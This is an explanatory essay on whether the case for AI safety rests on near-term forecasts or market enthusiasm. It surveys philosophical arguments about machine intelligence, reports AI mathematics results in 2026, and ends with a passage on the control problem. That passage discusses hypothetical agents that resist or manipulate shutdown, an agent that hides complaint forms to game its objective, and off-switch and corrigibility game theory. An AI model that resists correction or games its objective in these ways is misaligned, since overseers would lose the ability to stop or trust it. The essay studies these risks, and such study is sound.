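# Does the case for AI safety depend on near-term forecasts or on market enthusiasm?

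## What is the case for AI safety, and in what ways could it depend on forecasts or markets?

AI safety is the field of research and policy that tries to keep artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. The case for it is that advanced AI could do very great harm unless people first learn to oversee it reliably, and that work on this should be under way now. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) traces the worry to the computing pioneers Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener. But most people met the argument only after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in 2022, amid enormous investment and confident predictions that machines would soon match human beings. Some of those predictions were hype, meaning claims about AI's benefits or harms that go beyond the evidence. What would remain of the argument if the predictions failed or the investors left?

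Kelsey Piper (2024), in *How AI's booms and busts are a distraction*, a newsletter for the news site Vox, argued that a bust would in principle leave the case for AI safety untouched. Commentators were then calling generative AI (software that produces text, images or code) a bust, because companies had delayed new models and commercial uses were slow to appear. Piper thought many of them misjudged the technology, but she found a more sober version of their view plausible: the next round of very expensive models might fail to earn back its cost, and a duller period would follow. She rested the case for AI safety on two claims that such a period would not affect. The first is that there is no reason to think machines that reason as well as people are impossible, and that such machines would be enormously valuable. The second is that it would be very dangerous to release powerful systems that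 act on their own without oversight that "we don't actually know how to provide".

She did not expect the public to see it that way. She thought many people had come to understand "AI safety" as the claim that superintelligence (AI much more capable than people at nearly all intellectual tasks) would arrive within a few years. If it didn't, she expected to hear "it turns out we didn't need AI safety." She advised policymakers and citizens to separate whether investors' bets will pay off from where society is headed. When a company announces that it will build something powerful and dangerous and then fails, the right reaction is relief at having more time.

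Whether the case for AI safety depends on market enthusiasm is again an open question. In October, Mathis (2026) reported in *Can soaring AI avoid a crash landing?* that investors were "pulling back funding" even though Wall Street still believed that AI would transform the economy.

### The five premises

Piper's two claims contain more than two premises. In plain words, the case needs these:

- Possibility: people can build machines that reason as well as people do.
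- Incentive: people will try to build them.
- Control: nobody can yet oversee such machines reliably.
- Stakes: a failure of oversight could be catastrophic.
- Lead time: learning to oversee them takes long.

Possibility and incentive together make it likely that somebody will eventually build advanced AI, but they don't establish when. Control and stakes describe what could go wrong when that happens. So far the argument supports only the advice that people should learn to oversee such machines before they build them, and someone could accept this and do nothing for thirty years. The reason to start now depends on both lead time, the years of work needed before people can oversee advanced AI safely, and how soon the machines might arrive. If the preparation takes twenty years, there is time to spare if the machines are a century away, but the work is already late if they might come in fifteen.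 Piper leaves the lead-time premise unstated, and it is where the case depends most on forecasts.

Forecasts need a stated target. The usual one is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work, but definitions vary. Bengio and colleagues require it to equal or surpass human performance on "all or almost all cognitive tasks". *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, an introduction to a set of interviews for MIT Technology Review, uses the looser "whatever humans can do, and better". Other forecasters define their target by its effects and speak of transformative AI, which changes civilisation, for instance by doubling the rate of technological progress. A timeline is a person's probability distribution over when a stated level of AI will arrive. Somebody who gives AGI a one-in-five chance by 2030 may still think it more likely to come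 after 2045, so reaching 2030 without AGI would hardly refute their forecast.

In the control premise, oversight means people's ability to see what an AI system does, correct it and stop it. It matters most for agents, systems that take a series of actions towards a goal with little human direction. A person reads each of a chatbot's replies before anything happens, whereas an agent can "work on a problem for you for hours, days," as Yoshua Bengio put it in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *When Autonomous AI Tests the Limits of Oversight*. The danger grows if the agent is misaligned, meaning it pursues aims its makers or users did not intend. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes ways of assessing the risk of losing control among the research still to be done.

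How much the case depends on dates varies between versions of it. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) reduces it to two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. The paper then describes four ways humanity might survive. Scientific obstacles might keep AI from becoming that powerful, or humanity might ban the research. Powerful systems might have goals that give them no reason to destroy people, or people might reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones. The paper considers a period of a few thousand years, over which a bad decade for AI companies matters little. It notes that doubts about today's language models may bear more on the next few decades than on millennia. An argument on that timescale cannot settle by itself whether work should begin this year or in 2126.

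Carlsmith's argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) does set a date. Its first premise, as reproduced in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), is that by 2070 it will become "possible and financially feasible" to build AI that outperforms the best people at tasks which bring power, such as research, strategy and persuasion. Carlsmith gives each premise a probability, assuming the earlier ones hold, and multiplies them. The result therefore depends directly on a forecast, and halving the probability of such systems by 2070 while leaving the others unchanged would halve the estimated risk by 2070. If 2070 passes without such systems, his first premise is false, but the undated premise that they are possible may still be true. His premise also depends on costs, because it requires that building these systems be financially feasible.

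### Four kinds of dependence

The case for AI safety could depend on a forecast or a market in four ways. The forecast or market might affect whether a premise of the case is true, what evidence people have for that premise, how high a priority action should be, or how many people support acting.

A fall in share prices does not make the case for AI safety false, because share prices don't determine which machines can be built. In *After the AI Bubble Crashes*, the economist Baker (2026) describes how China's index of AI shares fell by 40% in 2026 while Chinese AI was taking a growing share of the world market. Investors seem to have stopped believing in the profits that the share prices implied, but the models worked as well as before.

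The incentive premise is more exposed to markets, because it concerns what people will do, and money partly motivates them. Cappelen and colleagues allow for this in a footnote, where they imagine progress stalling for lack of funds. But a crash would make the premise false only if it permanently stopped nearly everyone from trying to advance AI. Funding for AI and interest in it fell sharply in the mid-1970s and again around 1990, in periods known as AI winters, and the research recovered both times.

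A failed product can reveal something about the method behind it. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of large language models (systems trained on vast amounts of text), treated the letdown over OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025 as support for his doubts. In *Is this the moment when the Generative AI bubble finally deflates?*, he wrote that the technical foundation was "never strong enough to support the hype". One release is weak evidence even about one method, and that December Piper (2025), in *Looking back at a year of AI cope and progress*, judged that AI was not slowing down. Even if Marcus was right, his evidence would lengthen the timeline to superintelligence without showing that it is impossible. By Piper's account, he tends to tell her that it is possible and will need some new approach.

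Markets can also supply evidence, which complicates Piper's advice to look past them. Platformer's *The phony comforts of AI skepticism* argues that investors sometimes misjudge a whole sector but are usually right on average, so the quarter-trillion dollars that technology companies were planning to spend on AI infrastructure in a single year was a sign of "something real". That seems fair, but such spending mostly reflects an expectation of revenue, and AI could earn a great deal by making office workers more productive without coming near AGI. The spending also provides almost no evidence about whether anyone can oversee the resulting systems.

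A later date may also lower the priority of acting without making the danger less real. *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them*, Mark MacCarthy's commentary for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, accepts that protective measures will become necessary as AI approaches human intelligence. But it recommends that policymakers give most of their time for now to more urgent AI risks. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) sets out another argument about priorities. The argument is that AI can threaten humanity's existence only through human frailty, which people have good reasons to reduce anyway, so there is little need to spend much on scenarios of AI takeover. Someone could accept every step and still believe that such a takeover is possible.

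People who share a forecast can still disagree in this way. *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble* is a post on the forum of the effective altruism movement, which tries to do the most good with limited money. In the comments, one participant argued that a 10% chance of transformative AI this decade was enough to justify the movement's current spending. Another replied that the case for that spending also depends on how likely such AI is in later decades and on how dangerous the world's other catastrophes are, so the two could have agreed on the 10% and still disagreed about the budget.

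Piper expected a bust to damage support for AI safety. A legislator who backed a safety bill because voters feared imminent superintelligence may drop it once the fear passes, and a donor may also withdraw support, even though the machines haven't changed. Losing this support doesn't affect whether the case for AI safety is true today, but with fewer researchers and less money, the control problem would probably stay unsolved for longer.

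### A modest conclusion and a strong one

People draw a modest conclusion from these premises, that autonomous systems need reliable oversight, and a much stronger one, that losing control of AI could end humanity.

The modest case for AI safety depends little on forecasts, because agents are already in use. If progress stopped tomorrow, companies would still be giving software access to accounts and tools, and somebody would still need to be able to stop that software. The case also requires less pessimism than critics suppose. Yglesias (2024), in *What the AI debate is really about*, observed that relatively few of the people who raise safety concerns think humanity is doomed, and that nobody calls supporters of utilities regulation "electricity doomers". Even Newport, who rejects superintelligence outright, agrees in part. In *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still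 cause harm*, he wants AI companies to follow common-sense safety protocols in their research and to give up experiments he regards as reckless.

The strong conclusion rests on more assumptions. Bengio and colleagues describe a loss-of-control scenario as one in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. This would require systems able to undermine human control, a tendency in those systems to do so, and a setting that gives them the opportunity. Experts disagree widely about the odds. Some find the scenario implausible, while others take human extinction seriously as an outcome. Estimating the odds requires forecasting what future systems will be able to do and where people will use them.

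Even so, the strong conclusion does not depend on superintelligence. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) argues that AI could threaten humanity's existence without reaching human level in general. Cappelen and colleagues describe how AIs of roughly human ability could pose a threat through their numbers, with millions of them controlling much of the economy and its weapons. They also count more than extinction as humanity failing to survive, including a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years and a future in which people can no longer make meaningful choices. They would not count political control by AI that left people free in their private lives.

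### The parties to the debate

Safety advocates such as Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell hold that the world is unprepared for AGI whenever it comes. Russell said in *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* that the argument "isn't about imminence". Sceptics about current methods, such as Marcus, doubt that language models will lead to general intelligence, and Newport doubts that anything will lead to superintelligence. Researchers concerned with present harms, many of them under the label "AI ethics", often favour regulation too. But they fear, as Richards, Agüera y Arcas and Lajoie do in *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk*, that talk of extinction distracts from the damage AI can do to society today. Those who want faster development, often called accelerationists, see overregulation as the greater danger. One of their allies in Washington, the venture capitalist David Sacks, declared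 in 2025 that "The Doomer narratives were wrong". Some critics fit none of these groups, such as Scherer, who argues in *The Real AI Threat is the Bubble, not the Apocalypse* that the danger lies in the investment boom itself.

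## Can machines reason as well as people, whatever the market does?

The premise that machines could reason as well as people is much older than today's AI companies. Philosophers and mathematicians have debated it with arguments about brains, logic and computation, mostly without mentioning dates.

### Turing's replies to objections

The classic defence is *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950), written in the early days of electronic computers. Turing thought the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to discuss and replaced it with a test, the imitation game. In its usual form, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing asked "whether there are imaginable computers which would do well", rather than whether the computers of 1950 would.

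Part of Turing's answer was that a digital computer with enough memory and speed can mimic any discrete-state machine, meaning one that moves in jumps from one definite state to another. Engineers can therefore give a computer a new task by writing a new program instead of building a new kind of device. If some discrete-state machine could do well at the imitation game, an ordinary computer with enough memory and speed could too, given the right program. This doesn't establish that any such machine could, and Turing admitted that he had "no very convincing arguments of a positive nature". He spent much of the paper answering nine objections instead. His friend and fellow mathematical logician Robin Gandy said the paper was meant less as a contribution to philosophy than as propaganda.

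Several of the objections Turing discussed are still common. Some people listed things they said no machine would ever do, such as learn from experience, use words properly or do something really new. Turing thought they were generalising from the machines they had seen, which had narrow purposes and very small memories. Ada Lovelace had written in 1843 that the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's unfinished mechanical computer, could do only what people knew how to order it to do. Turing replied that machines often surprised him. He also suggested writing a program that simulated a child's mind and then educating it, and he expected its teacher to know little about what was going on inside it. Others hoped that machines could not think because the consequences would be dreadful, and Turing offered them consolation without trying to refute them.

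If these replies work, they remove reasons for thinking that machines can't reason, but they don't show that machines can. Turing also predicted in 1950 that in about fifty years, a computer with a memory of about a billion binary digits would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have at most a 70% chance of identifying it after five minutes. No such machine existed by 2000, but this doesn't weaken his replies, because none of them relied on the forecast.

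### The brain as a working example

The best positive evidence is the human brain. Brains consist of ordinary matter and they reason, so at least one arrangement of matter can reason as well as a person. The philosopher David Chalmers turned this into two arguments. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, first argues from emulation, which means simulating the brain's internal processes closely enough to reproduce roughly the same patterns of behaviour:

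- The human brain is a machine, in the sense that its parts obey laws and interact in lawful ways.
- People will eventually have the capacity to emulate this machine.
- If they emulate it, there will be AI of human level.

His other argument is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should in principle be able to produce such intelligence much faster.

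Both arguments have gaps. A working example shows that matter can reason, but engineers may still be unable to reproduce it. Evolution may have needed an enormous amount of luck, or a history too complicated to repeat. Chalmers also concedes that every path to AI had proved surprisingly difficult by 2010, and that the failure of so many reasonable-looking predictions should change people's prior beliefs "in significant ways". So a long run of failed forecasts counts a little against the possibility premise, because it is evidence that the problem is harder than it looked. Chalmers still thought the balance of considerations distinctly favoured eventual success.

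A critic could also deny that the brain is a machine. On a strong form of dualism, something non-physical affects what the brain does, and engineers might be unable to reproduce it. Chalmers is sympathetic to some forms of dualism about consciousness, but he sees little evidence for this one. He doesn't regard the matter as entirely settled.

### Chalmers's argument for superintelligence

The emulation and evolution arguments support only the opening premise of a longer argument. Chalmers uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for superintelligence, which he imagines as far above the cleverest person as that person is above a mouse. His argument then runs:

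1. People will build AI before long.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after.
4. So AI++ will eventually exist.

Chalmers adds the words "absent defeaters" to every line.

Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. He chose these periods to be conservative, noting that I. J. Good had predicted an ultraintelligent machine by 2000 and that Eliezer Yudkowsky, in a 1996 article he later disowned, had predicted a singularity by 2021. Both dates have passed, but the timeframe in Chalmers's argument extends for centuries.

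A defeater is anything that prevents intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. Chalmers's examples include a lack of desire to build AI, active prevention (for instance by law), disasters such as a nuclear war, and shortages of resources, including money. A market crash could therefore be a defeater while it lasted. People would still have the capacity to build AI, but they couldn't use it until the money came back.

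The qualification "absent defeaters" annoyed some listeners. In an account of one of Chalmers's talks published by IEET, a technology think tank, the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci took it to mean absent anything that might get in the way, and complained that Chalmers would not define AI. If a defeater were anything that stopped superintelligence, the argument would be nearly empty. The written version avoids this problem because it doesn't count every obstacle as a defeater. If the brain turned out to be impossible to emulate, or if people were not clever enough to design AI, a premise of the argument would be false instead.

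The step from AI to AI+ depends on how people build the first AI. Chalmers argues that they will probably use an extendible method, one they can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction isn't obviously extendible, since parents who get better at it don't have cleverer children. Brain emulation may not be extendible either, because a more accurate copy of a brain is still as clever as the original. Machine learning looks more promising, because researchers can improve the learning algorithm or train the system for longer.

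Superintelligence also requires that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems, which Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis. If each generation of AI designs a successor that is 10% more intelligent, then after 49 generations the systems are more than a hundred times as intelligent as the first. But if the gains halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the total improvement never passes about 21%. Chalmers considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious obstacle of this kind, though he thinks a lack of motivation is more likely to prevent superintelligence.

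The case for AI safety does not need the last two steps. Someone who thinks, like Newport, that superintelligence is a fairy tale can reject the proportionality thesis and still accept that people could build machines that reason as well as they do.

### Gödel's theorem

The logician Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent formal system powerful enough to do arithmetic contains statements it can neither prove nor disprove. He showed how to construct one for each such system, which amounts to "this system cannot prove this sentence". The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that this separates minds from machines. In his argument, a computer that proves theorems is in effect a formal system, so there is such a sentence that it cannot prove, but a person looking at the system from outside can see that the sentence is true. The physicist Roger Penrose developed a related argument that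 no computational machine could ever emulate human thought.

Turing had already answered an early version of this objection. He pointed out that nobody has proved that the human intellect is free of similar limits, and that people often give wrong answers themselves. A person who finds a question that one machine can't answer has beaten only that machine, and another might be able to answer it.

Lucas's argument has a further problem. Gödel's reasoning shows that the sentence is true if the system is consistent, and the system can usually prove this too. To assert the sentence outright, the person has to know that the system is consistent. That may be easy for a short list of axioms, but it is hard to see how anybody would know it about a machine complicated enough to reason like a human being.

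Penrose believes that the brain is a physical system that relies on quantum processes no algorithm can reproduce. Chalmers instead replies that, even if Penrose is right, engineers might build artificial systems that use the same processes. The need for such systems would be a serious setback for efforts to reach human-level AI with ordinary computers and would probably cause a long delay, but it wouldn't make human-level machines impossible.

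It is also unclear why the limit should matter in practice. An AI system doesn't have to prove its own Gödel sentence to write software, plan a military campaign or persuade someone to hand over their savings.

### Skill that nobody can write down

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who criticised AI research from the 1960s onwards, argued that human skill does not consist of following rules. An experienced driver doesn't consult a list of instructions before braking. If nobody can write the rules down, programmers can't put them into a machine.

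Turing had considered a similar argument and agreed with part of it. He thought no one could write rules of conduct for every eventuality, even for traffic lights, since a faulty light might show red and green together. But he distinguished rules of conduct, which people can consciously follow, from laws of behaviour, which describe what a body does whether or not its owner knows them. A person can lack a complete set of rules and still obey such laws. Observers also can't conclude that there are no such laws just because they haven't found any. Turing had written a small program for the Manchester computer that took one sixteen-figure number and returned another, and he defied anyone to learn enough about the program from its output to predict the next result.

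Chalmers notes that Dreyfus's argument leaves open the possibility that the brain is another sort of mechanical system, such as a network of simple connected units. This is roughly how today's AI works. Engineers train a neural network on examples instead of writing rules for recognising a face or finishing a sentence, and the network develops skills they could not have specified. Dreyfus may well have found a serious fault in the method used in his day, when programmers tried to express knowledge as explicit symbols and rules.

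### The Chinese room

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a book of instructions. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. The person follows the instructions to choose which symbols to pass back, and the answers are so good that the people outside believe they are talking to a Chinese speaker. Yet the person understands neither the questions nor the answers. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding, because a computer does only what the person in the room does.

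Philosophers still disagree about whether Searle was right, but this hardly matters to the case for AI safety. His thought experiment assumes that the room gives excellent answers and concerns only what it still lacks, so it can't rule out machines that perform well. Chalmers therefore measures intelligence by behaviour alone. He argues that if machines produce apparently superintelligent outputs, they will transform the world whether or not they are conscious.

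A critic might make the stronger claim that a system without understanding will eventually fail at tasks that require it. That claim would be relevant to capability, but it is a prediction about performance. The critic would have to support it with evidence about what machines fail to do, which the Chinese room does not provide.

Geoffrey Jefferson, a professor, said in a lecture that no machine could equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of emotions it had felt. Turing responded by imagining an examiner who questions the machine about its choice of words and gets sensible replies. He argued that anyone who would still need to be the machine to accept that it thinks should apply the same standard to other people.

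### Is human-like thinking too hard to learn?

Most of these objections are that machines lack something in principle. A more recent one is about what can be built in practice. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) accept for the sake of argument that human thought is a form of computation. They quote the philosopher Jerry Fodor's remark that "possible in principle bakes no bread", and offer a proof that creating human-like AI by machine learning is computationally intractable.

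They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, working under ideal conditions. Dr. Ingenia has perfect data about what people do in different situations and free use of any machine-learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. The task is to find an algorithm *A*, describable within some fixed length, that behaves slightly more like a human than a random guesser would. In symbols, for a situation *s* drawn from the data,

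Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ| / |*B*| + ε(*n*)

Here *B* is the set of all possible behaviours, *B*ₛ is the set of those that a person might show in situation *s*, and *n* measures how complex the situations are. If there are 100 possible behaviours and a person might show 5 of them, random guessing succeeds 5% of the time, and *A* has to beat that by a margin ε. The margin can shrink as situations get more complex, though not too quickly. Dr. Ingenia doesn't have to succeed every time, as long as the chance of success is not negligible.

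The proof shows that learning human-like behaviour is at least as hard as Perfect-vs-Chance, a problem already known to be intractable. Each example in Perfect-vs-Chance pairs a string of binary digits with a single digit. Either some short, efficient program predicts the single digit perfectly, or no program of that length does appreciably better than a coin toss, and the task is to find out which. Suppose Dr. Ingenia had a fast method that could learn from any source of examples. Running it on the Perfect-vs-Chance examples would reveal the answer, since the method would beat chance only in the first case. A fast method for learning human-like behaviour would therefore solve an intractable problem quickly, so there can't be one. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to be anything like a human mind.

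The weak point is the phrase "any source of examples". Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, objects that human behaviour is one particular source, and a highly structured one. Human chess moves, for example, follow the rules of chess. The proof shows that some sources of examples are too hard to learn from, which computer scientists already knew, but it doesn't show that human behaviour is one of them. Guerzhoy replaces human behaviour with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The same proof would then show that learning to classify the photographs, or even to tell dark pictures from bright ones, is intractable, although neural networks have classified them successfully for years.

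Van Rooij and colleagues might try to repair the proof by arguing that people can carry out any algorithm, including ones like the scrambling functions used in cryptography, whose workings nobody can infer from their outputs. Guerzhoy doubts that people can do this in their heads, because their working memory is limited. If they use pen and paper, data that includes the intermediate steps might be easier to learn from. A repaired proof would also have to deal with inductive bias, a learning system's built-in tendency to favour some patterns over others. The networks that first did well on ImageNet had a structure suited to images, and some structure might suit human behaviour too.

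Guerzhoy's objection seems to defeat the proof as it stands. He doesn't claim to have shown that machines can learn human-like cognition, and nobody else has proved it. If the proof were repaired, it would undermine the confident prediction that machine learning will soon produce a human-like mind, which was van Rooij and colleagues' main target. But much of the safety worry would remain, because a machine could outdo people at research or strategy without thinking or behaving much like them.

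### What AI did in 2026

What AI systems have already done also provides a test of these objections that doesn't rely on forecasts. The most striking example concerns the Riemann hypothesis, which was perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859, and it concerns the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. As Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, the hypothesis is that all the function's non-trivial zeros lie on a single line, which implies the best possible bound on how far the number of primes can stray from its expected value.

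On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had discovered working with the company's model Claude. Williams (2026) notes in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof was released as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a mathematical argument, without an ordinary paper. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the proof was correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had confirmed that it proved the right statement, and several separate checking programs had accepted the proof.

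Alpöge himself contributed a great deal to the proof. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that he steered the search from a simpler mathematical setting towards one where two ideas might work together, and that he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, cites a Quanta Magazine report that contrasts these months of expert guidance with 377 results that OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt. OpenAI's results are therefore better evidence of how much AI can do without help, though the Riemann proof better shows how far its reasoning can reach.

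AI systems have also done well on problems that other people chose for them. In September 2026 a model came close to a perfect score on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard math problems. These results make it hard to maintain that machines can't reason about mathematics or can only repeat what people have told them. They don't rule out every argument about difficulty. Silicon Reckoner's *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty (summary)*, which appeared before the Riemann proof, argues that finding proofs will remain difficult for automated systems as well as for people. The Riemann proof is hardly a counterexample, since it took months and filled 17 million lines, but the machine and its guide did find it.

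Mathematics is an unusually favourable subject for AI because a computer can check whether a proof is right. Research on AI itself is messier. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI reported a test in which models tried and failed to match a training method that human researchers had recently devised. This result bears most directly on Chalmers's step from AI to more intelligent AI, if the AI is supposed to take that step itself. A single result is not enough to establish a permanent limit, or general intelligence in the case of a success in mathematics. But such failures are worth recording. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, warns that reports of AI's contributions to AI research are biased towards successes, which makes them hard to generalise from.

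### Possible in principle, by present methods, and by when

People often conflate three claims: that machines could reason as well as people, that today's methods will produce such machines, and that they will arrive by a particular date. The evidence is much stronger for some of these claims than for others.

The claim that machines could in principle reason as well as people is well supported. Gödel's theorem doesn't rule it out, Dreyfus's objection applies mainly to an older method, Searle's is about understanding, and van Rooij and colleagues grant the possibility. A discovery about the brain would overturn the claim if it showed, for instance, that human reasoning depends on a process engineers cannot reproduce.

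Whether present methods are enough is much less certain. The results in mathematics make that more plausible than it was even a year ago, but Epoch AI's test is a reason for caution, and Marcus still expects that a new approach will be necessary. If he is right, machines that reason as well as people are still possible, but nobody yet knows how to build them.

None of this shows when human-level AI will arrive. Chalmers wrote in 2010 that he would be surprised to see it within three decades, though he thought it more likely than not before 2100. Someone who expects it in 2300 can without contradiction accept his opening premise, agree with Turing's replies and admire the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

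## Why would autonomous systems need oversight that we do not yet know how to provide?

A machine is not dangerous merely because it reasons as well as a person. The case for AI safety also needs the control and stakes premises, and the usual defence of both starts from the fact that people find it hard to state exactly what they want.

### From a faulty objective to a machine that resists correction

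King Midas wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, and he starved because the wish covered food. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, uses the legend to illustrate the risk of giving an AI system a rough substitute for what people want. Norbert Wiener warned of the same risk in 1960. Suppose a company tells an agent to reduce customer complaints. The agent could improve the service, but it could also hide the complaint form. A weak system might never think of hiding the form. A more capable one will find more ways to improve the service and more ways to hide complaints, so greater ability can make a faulty objective more harmful.

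A machine can't finish its task, whatever that task is, after somebody switches it off, so a system that plans ahead has a reason to keep running even if its makers gave it no instinct for self-preservation. As Stuart Russell puts it, you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. Money, computing power and access to other systems are also useful for nearly any task.

Suppose an agent gets 10 points for finishing a job and none if somebody switches it off first, which it thinks has a 30% chance of happening. It can expect 7 points if it leaves the switch alone and 10 if it disables the switch. Its designer might try to fix this by awarding points for a shutdown. An award of 10 makes the agent indifferent to whether anyone presses the switch, but with an award of 11 it does best by getting somebody to press it. *The shutdown problem* (2024) proves three theorems which suggest that this difficulty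 is general. Agents that meet some innocent-looking conditions will often try to stop people from pressing the switch or get them to press it, even when this means giving up other things the agents value.

All this assumes that AI systems pursue objectives roughly as these imaginary agents do. Neth concedes that nothing in the transformer, the design behind today's language models, obviously works like a rule for maximising expected value. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think that training for success produces such behaviour anyway. Their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), makes the best-known case for the strong conclusion. Kraus (2025) repeats their example of the chess program Stockfish in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review of the book for Lawfare. Stockfish defends its pieces and lays traps as though it wanted to win, whether or not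 it feels anything about winning. Agents that companies train to complete long tasks might become persistent in the same way. That is an empirical claim, so the behaviour of real agents is better evidence for or against it than any theorem.

### The off-switch game

Turing suggested in a 1951 broadcast that people might keep thinking machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell (2016) worked out when a machine would let people switch it off. In their game, a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait while a person either approves it or presses the off switch. The robot aims to do what is best for the person but is unsure what that is.

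Neth works through an example of Russell's. Rob, an AI assistant, is considering booking an expensive hotel for its user, Alice. As far as Rob knows, the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60. The average is 10, so booking is better than doing nothing, which is worth 0. If Rob asks first, there is a 60% chance that Alice would like the hotel and agrees, which is worth 30 on average, and a 40% chance that she refuses, which is worth 0. Asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18, which is 8 more than booking without asking, because it avoids the bookings she would have disliked.

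In general, if *U* is the value of the action to the person, the advantage of waiting over the robot's best alternative is

Δ = min{ Pr(*U* > 0) × E[*U* | *U* > 0], Pr(*U* < 0) × E[−*U* | *U* < 0] }

For the hotel, the advantage is the smaller of 18 and 8, which is 8. The advantage is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot is unsure whether the action is good or bad. Such a robot has a reason to protect its own off switch, because a person who presses it gives the robot information about what she wants.

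The proof assumes that the person always approves good actions and rejects bad ones. Neth shows how much the result depends on this assumption. Suppose Rob is more confident and thinks the hotel is worth between −10 and 90 to Alice. Booking outright is now worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5, so Rob still asks, but the advantage is small. If more than about 1.2% of Alice's answers are misleading, because Rob mishears her or she doesn't know what she wants, Rob does better to book without asking. By the same arithmetic, the less confident Rob would keep asking until about 31% of her answers were misleading.

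A machine should sometimes ignore a person who tries to switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which nobody would want the toddler to be able to switch off. But a robot with mistaken beliefs could also ignore a sensible adult. The off-switch game was supposed to spare designers from having to specify people's preferences correctly. Neth points out that designers would instead have to give the robot the right starting beliefs about those preferences, which is presumably just as hard.

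*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops a different assumption, that the person knows everything the AI knows. In its example, a user wants an AI assistant to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs the old or new version of its operating system, and the assistant knows which version its code suits. On the old version, suitable code is worth 3 and unsuitable code, which crashes the computer, is worth −5. On the new version, the values are 5 and −1. All four combinations are equally likely, and running nothing is worth 0.

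If the assistant always asks, the user's best policy is to refuse on the old version and agree on the new one, which gives an average payoff of 1. The average rises to 7/4 if the assistant runs old-style code without asking and asks only about new-style code. So an assistant that has exactly the same goals as its user will sometimes act without asking her, even though she is perfectly rational. An observer could not easily distinguish it from an assistant with goals of its own. Giving the user more information doesn't reliably help, and can make the assistant ask less often.

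Designers can't simply make a machine as unsure as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot with too little confidence in its own estimates is ineffective, and that it loses more usefulness when it has more actions to choose from. They also warn that a robot with another way of learning what people want might disable its off switch and learn what they want that way before deciding what to do.

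Researchers have made some progress. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) specifies a small set of objectives that guarantees an agent will accept correction in an adapted version of the game. But a proof covers only the agents that satisfy its assumptions. *The Veto Variable* (2026) conjectures that AI systems will by default act as if their goals were settled. If so, results about uncertain agents would not apply to them. The paper also sets out the best reply, from the researcher Paul Christiano, that training which rewards deference and penalises attempts to avoid shutdown might make deference stable. It is unknown whether deference would remain stable in situations unlike those in training. Neth concludes that the problem of making AI defer to people is "not yet solved".

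### Supervising a machine that nobody practises running

The control premise also has an ordinary engineering version that requires neither game theory nor superintelligence. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) discusses chemical plants and aircraft. Designers who think human operators are unreliable automate whatever they can, and leave the operators to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

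Taking over requires skills that the operator no longer uses. An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new level with a few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. After a long period of only watching, the experienced operator may be no more skilled than a beginner. The operator also takes over after something has gone wrong, when the work demands more skill than usual. Bainbridge noted a concern that automated plants were relying on people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would never have the chance to learn those skills.

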